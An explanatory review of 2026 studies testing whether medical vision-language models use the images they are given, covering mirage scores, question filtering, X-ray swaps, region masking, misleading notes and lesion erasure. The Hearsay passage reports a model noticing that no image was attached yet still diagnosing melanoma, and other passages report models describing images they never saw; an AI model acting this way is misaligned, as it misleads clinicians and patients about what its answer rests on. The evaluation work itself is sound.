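Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. Without images, the four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Scores on the medical tests were at the upper end of the range.

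The mirage score does not correct for guessing. One of the medical tests consists of 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that answers 70% of them correctly with images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 50/70, or 71%, even though it used no information from the text. Guessing inflates the score less when questions have more options. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, for a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing leaves 45.5 points with images and 23.9 without, so the text still accounts for about 53% of the model's accuracy above chance.

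Asadi and colleagues also write that, on every test, each model's accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy it gained from seeing them. Their counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on two tests. On one of them, MedXpertQA-MM, the model got 37.9% right without images and gained 39.9 percentage points with them. The counts may come from a different run.

ReXVQA is a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, which cannot process images, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers. On held-out questions, it scored higher than every frontier model they compared it with, and more than 10% higher than radiologists on average.

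The small model was trained on questions from the same source, while the radiologists had not practised on them. Its higher score shows that many of the answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions and options. This doesn't show that the frontier models used the same patterns, but their scores on ReXVQA can't rule that out.

### Why telling a model to guess lowers its score

Test designers often look for questions that don't need the image by removing it and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests they tried when they told it the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and the reason for it. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 university subjects, its accuracy was lower when guessing in 23 subjects, higher in 5 and equal in 2.

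They suggest that the two prompts lead the model to answer in different ways. When the prompt says the image is missing, the model chooses the answer that seems most likely from the question, as a person would. When the prompt doesn't mention this, the model answers as though it had the image and describes one that fits its answer. It may be using patterns absorbed from similar questions in training, which it does not use when it reasons openly about the odds. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the test, which is one piece of evidence for such patterns.

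This explanation is a hypothesis, since the researchers did not examine the model's internal workings. The guessing prompt also asked for a reason, which could have affected the score by itself. Whatever the cause, a designer who screens questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that it can answer without the image.

### What the B-Clean filter removes

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing a group of models on an existing test:

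1. Ask every model every question, silently leaving out the images.
2. Delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Compare the models on the remaining questions, with the images.

An optional extra step trains a text-only model on the test's patterns and also deletes the questions that model can answer. The table shows results without this step. Each cell gives accuracy on the full test, then on the remaining questions.

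| Test | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

The filter deletes many questions that do need the image. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − (4/5)³, or 49%, of the questions. The filter removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA, so luck could account for a large part of the removals.

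The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because every model got them wrong when given only the text. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answer to the same question would score zero on them. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random choice among five options, which suggests that misleading text was still leading it to wrong answers. The fall from 61.5% to 15.4% therefore does not measure how much of its original score came from text.

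Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering. The filtering also doesn't measure whether or how a model uses the image. A model may use the image on a deleted question even though it could have answered without it. On a question that remains, it may rely on a shortcut in the image, such as a chest drain.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

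*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) shows why removing images can mislead. The researchers tested eight systems with public weights: five multimodal models, two language models that received only the question, and a vision-only reference that did not use the question. The reference was a set of simple classifiers, one for each finding, built on the RAD-DINO foundation model.

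When the researchers replaced every X-ray with the same picture of random noise, the vision-only reference still gave 65.1% of its originally correct answers. Each of its classifiers gave one fixed answer to the noise, usually "yes", and that answer was often right. By the logic of the mirage score, the reference would seem to get most of its accuracy from text, even though it receives no text.

Three of the multimodal models had the opposite default. When they answered a question about noise or a photograph of a cat, they always answered "no". One of them, Gemma-4-26B, responded to the cat photograph 1,562 times that it could not answer because there was no chest. A system's accuracy without a proper X-ray therefore depends on its default answer and how often that answer is correct.

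Lotfinia and colleagues' main test instead gives the system a real X-ray from another patient. They had 2,548 yes-or-no questions, of which 1,852 asked whether a particular finding was present. (The rest asked whether a sentence from a report was accurate.) They took the questions about findings that a system had answered correctly and swapped the X-ray in two ways:

- The new X-ray has the same label for the finding, so the answer should stay the same.
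- The new X-ray has the opposite label, so the answer should change.

Their measure, the swap specificity premium, is the percentage of answers that change after the opposite-label swap minus the percentage that change after the same-label swap. The vision-only reference changed 59.5% of its answers when the label was reversed. It kept 82.3% when the label stayed the same, so it changed 17.7%. Its premium is

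59.5 − 17.7 = 41.8

The subtraction corrects for answers that would change with any new picture. A system that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100.

The premium also equals the system's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1 on the replacement X-rays, because each question has one replacement with the finding and one without, and the expected response to each swap is the correct answer for the new X-ray. A premium of 41.8 therefore means that sensitivity and specificity average 70.9%, which is mediocre.

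| System | Accuracy, all questions | Changed, opposite label | Changed, same label | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only reference | 72.2% (findings only) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
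| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

(Gemma's premium differs slightly from the subtraction because it declined to answer some of the swapped questions.)

Lotfinia and colleagues sort the systems into three groups. Those in the first four rows use the image. Those in the last three ignore it, including LLaVA-Med, a medical model that received every X-ray and answered "yes" every time. They call Mistral unstable because its answers changed about equally often under both swaps. Mistral also nearly always answered "no", with "yes" answers to only 8.4% of the questions about findings. The systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert.

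The four image users kept between 40% and 52% of their correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite label. These percentages can overstate how often a model relied on the text, because a model that reads X-rays poorly will misread many of the replacements, and it then gives the same answer as a model that ignored them. The vision-only reference had no text and still kept 40.5%. The three multimodal image users kept only 6 to 11 points more, and even that gap may exist because they read the images less well than the reference did.

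### What the text-only control shows

MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% on the whole set without seeing any X-rays, which was higher than the scores of two of the multimodal models. That figure excludes the questions the model declined to answer, and counting those as wrong lowers the score to 49.8%. Always answering "no" would have scored 52.0%.

The control scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where every finding was present, beating Gemma by 4.5 points on the questions both answered. It scored this high because it answered "yes" to nearly every question, and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. On 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers, the control scored 46.4%.

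Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, removes this advantage because any constant answer scores 50%. On the 1,976 questions that can't be answered reliably without the X-ray, the control had a balanced accuracy of 53.0%, Gemma 63.4% and the vision-only reference 66.0%. Gemma, the best multimodal model, scored only about 10 points higher than the control, which was not shown the X-rays.

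### How a shortcut can pass the swap test

A positive premium shows that something in the X-ray affects the answer and correlates with the label, but that something may not be the disease. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement X-rays only on the finding in question, so the patient's other illnesses, any tubes and the type of machine could differ along with it.

Chest drains show how serious this can be. In Li and colleagues' pneumothorax collection, 74% of images with a collapsed lung showed a drain, as did 11% of the other images. A program that answered "yes" whenever it detected a drain, without assessing the lungs, would have a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 89%. On swaps drawn from that collection, its premium would be 74 + 89 − 100 = 63, higher than that of any of the eight systems.

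More careful matching can rule out particular cues. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the analysis on 680 questions where both replacements showed the chest from the same direction as the original. The image users' premiums were then between 16.1 and 33.5, so they did not depend entirely on the direction of the X-ray. Matching on drains or scanners would require records of them, as with the hip fractures.

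Researchers can also replace the image with one that looks similar but has a different correct answer. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) includes such pairs among its six image conditions, along with blank images and images cut into shuffled squares. Similar-looking images should differ in fewer irrelevant ways, but they still come from different patients.

### Hiding the part that a radiologist marked

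Lotfinia and colleagues also tested which part of the X-ray mattered. For the 452 questions where the finding was present, radiologists had drawn a box around it. The researchers blacked out the box and counted how many correct answers changed. As a control, they blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

| System | Changed, marked region hidden | Changed, equal region hidden elsewhere |
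|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Vision-only reference | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Hiding the marked region affected the answers more than hiding another region did, so the systems got some of their information from the right place. Unlike a heatmap, this test measures the effect on the answer. But the vision-only reference, which agreed best with the labels, was the least affected.

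There are several possible reasons. The vision-only reference might rely on a shortcut elsewhere in the image or on real signs of disease outside the box. Some findings had several boxes, and the researchers hid only one at a time. The reference also answered "yes" to about 95% of these questions, so hiding part of the evidence may have lowered its scores without pushing many below the cut-off.

Radiologists also often gave the same answer with the black rectangle in place. Two of them read 100 of these X-rays with and without it, and were told to judge from the rest of the image if it covered what they needed. One changed 38.4% of the correct answers and the other only 13.3%. The first radiologist judged that just 50 of the 100 rectangles covered the main location of the finding. On the cases with accurately placed rectangles, the two figures rose to 62.2% and 24.4%. So an unchanged answer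 is not enough to show that a system used a shortcut.

The systems' confidence did not indicate which answers depended on the marked region. Qwen's confidence averaged 82.3% on correct answers that changed when the region was hidden and 93.5% on correct answers that stayed the same.

### Radiologists on a balanced set

The same two radiologists answered 200 questions, with the finding present in half of them. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems that used the images erred mainly by raising false alarms, reporting the finding in 40% to 49% of the X-rays without it.

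The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because they saw images 512 pixels across, while the systems received versions 224 pixels across, with about a fifth as many pixels. Software also derived the reference answers from radiologists' reports, so some may be wrong.

The choice of questions can reverse the ranking. In a second set of 80 X-rays, the finding asked about was always present. Three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time. A model with no diagnostic skill can outscore radiologists when the test has no cases where the finding is absent.

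### When the text and the image disagree

In hospitals, a model will often receive notes along with the X-ray. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 240 chest X-rays. Each model had to choose one of 12 labels. The researchers then added misleading information to the cases the model had got right from the image alone.

A preliminary note pointing to the wrong finding changed 78.1% of the models' correct answers on average. A misleading earlier report changed 60.9%, and a misleading reason for the examination changed 45.6%. When misleading text changed an answer, the new answer matched the text 74.6% of the time, compared with the 9% expected if models chose at random among the 11 wrong labels. Misleading images, such as another patient's earlier X-ray, also changed many answers, but only 17.6% of the new answers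 matched the finding the images suggested.

From the image alone, the models' accuracy ranged from 8.3%, the rate expected from random choice, to 35.8%. Some of their correct answers were therefore lucky guesses that any change might have reversed. In a small trial, GPT-5.5 followed misleading text less often when the prompt included a warning about possible conflicts.

A few words about the patient can lead a model to diagnose an image it never received. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, told models that an image was attached, sent none, and varied the patient's age, sex and race. Claude Opus 4.7 always refused to diagnose a "skin mole" when the prompt gave no patient details. When the patient was described as a 65-year-old white man, it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 attempts. In 62 of those, it noted in its reasoning that the image was missing but still entered the diagnosis on the form. When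 "mole" was changed to "lesion", it refused all 100 times.

GPT-5.4 gave diagnoses for every type of patient, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never gave one. Melanoma is more common in older white men, so the text was a sensible clue to risk. But a doctor who already knows the patient's age and race gains nothing from a model that repeats the risk they imply.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked in the internal activity of two open models for signs that an answer did not depend on the image, even when the image was provided. They counted an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. A simple classifier identified these answers from the internal activity with 72% accuracy in one model and 61% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

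They suggest that a model producing a mirage either answers from patterns in the text or forms an internal picture of something that isn't there, and that cleaning up the questions would not prevent the second kind. The evidence for this division is indirect, and their definition can't separate an answer that ignored the image from one that both the image and the text supported. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that they never showed the models a wrong image, which would have helped to distinguish these two cases.

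### Erasing the lesion from images shown to newer models

Lotfinia and colleagues tested no commercial models, and the commercial models in *Mirage* date from 2025. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) tested nine newer ones on 31 October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. It used chest X-rays, colonoscopy pictures, breast ultrasounds, and brain and body scans.

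Gurram used software to erase the lesion from 219 images and fill the gap with plausible tissue. For the control images, the software erased a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. The sensitivity gap is the share of erased-lesion images on which the model reports the finding as absent or refers the case to a doctor, minus the same share for the control images. Like the swap premium, it is 0 for a model that responds equally to both edits and 1 for a perfect model. Erasing the lesion is a much cleaner intervention test than swapping patients because the patient, the machine and any tubes outside the edited patches stay the same.

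| Model | Finding reported after erasing the lesion | Finding reported on healthy images | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

Models reported findings much less often on healthy, unedited images than on images with the lesion erased, though the comparison is rough because the mix of image types differed between the two sets. Gurram suggests that models report erased lesions because a question that names a finding makes its presence seem likely, but that can't be the whole explanation given this difference. Something left in the edited images apparently suggested disease. It could have been a trace of the lesion, a real sign in the surrounding tissue, or a shortcut cue that accompanies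 disease.

The erased images may well still contain traces of the lesion. Two trainee physicians read 32 of them without knowing what the software had done and still reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings, about as often as the models did. The erasures were most convincing in colonoscopy, where the models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. The evidence that the models rely on something other than the lesion is therefore stronger in colonoscopy than in the overall figures.

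Claude Opus 5.5 did particularly poorly on chest X-rays, with a sensitivity gap of −0.05. It was slightly less likely to deny the finding when the finding itself was removed than when another patch was removed. The difference amounts to about two cases out of only 41 X-rays, so the true gap could well be positive.

Gurram also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and had a gap of 0.758, far better than any of the commercial models. But on X-rays from a new source, it missed all 48 collapsed lungs. The first stage of its training included only four images of the condition. After Gurram retrained it with more of these images, it found 53 of 100 collapsed lungs in new patients.
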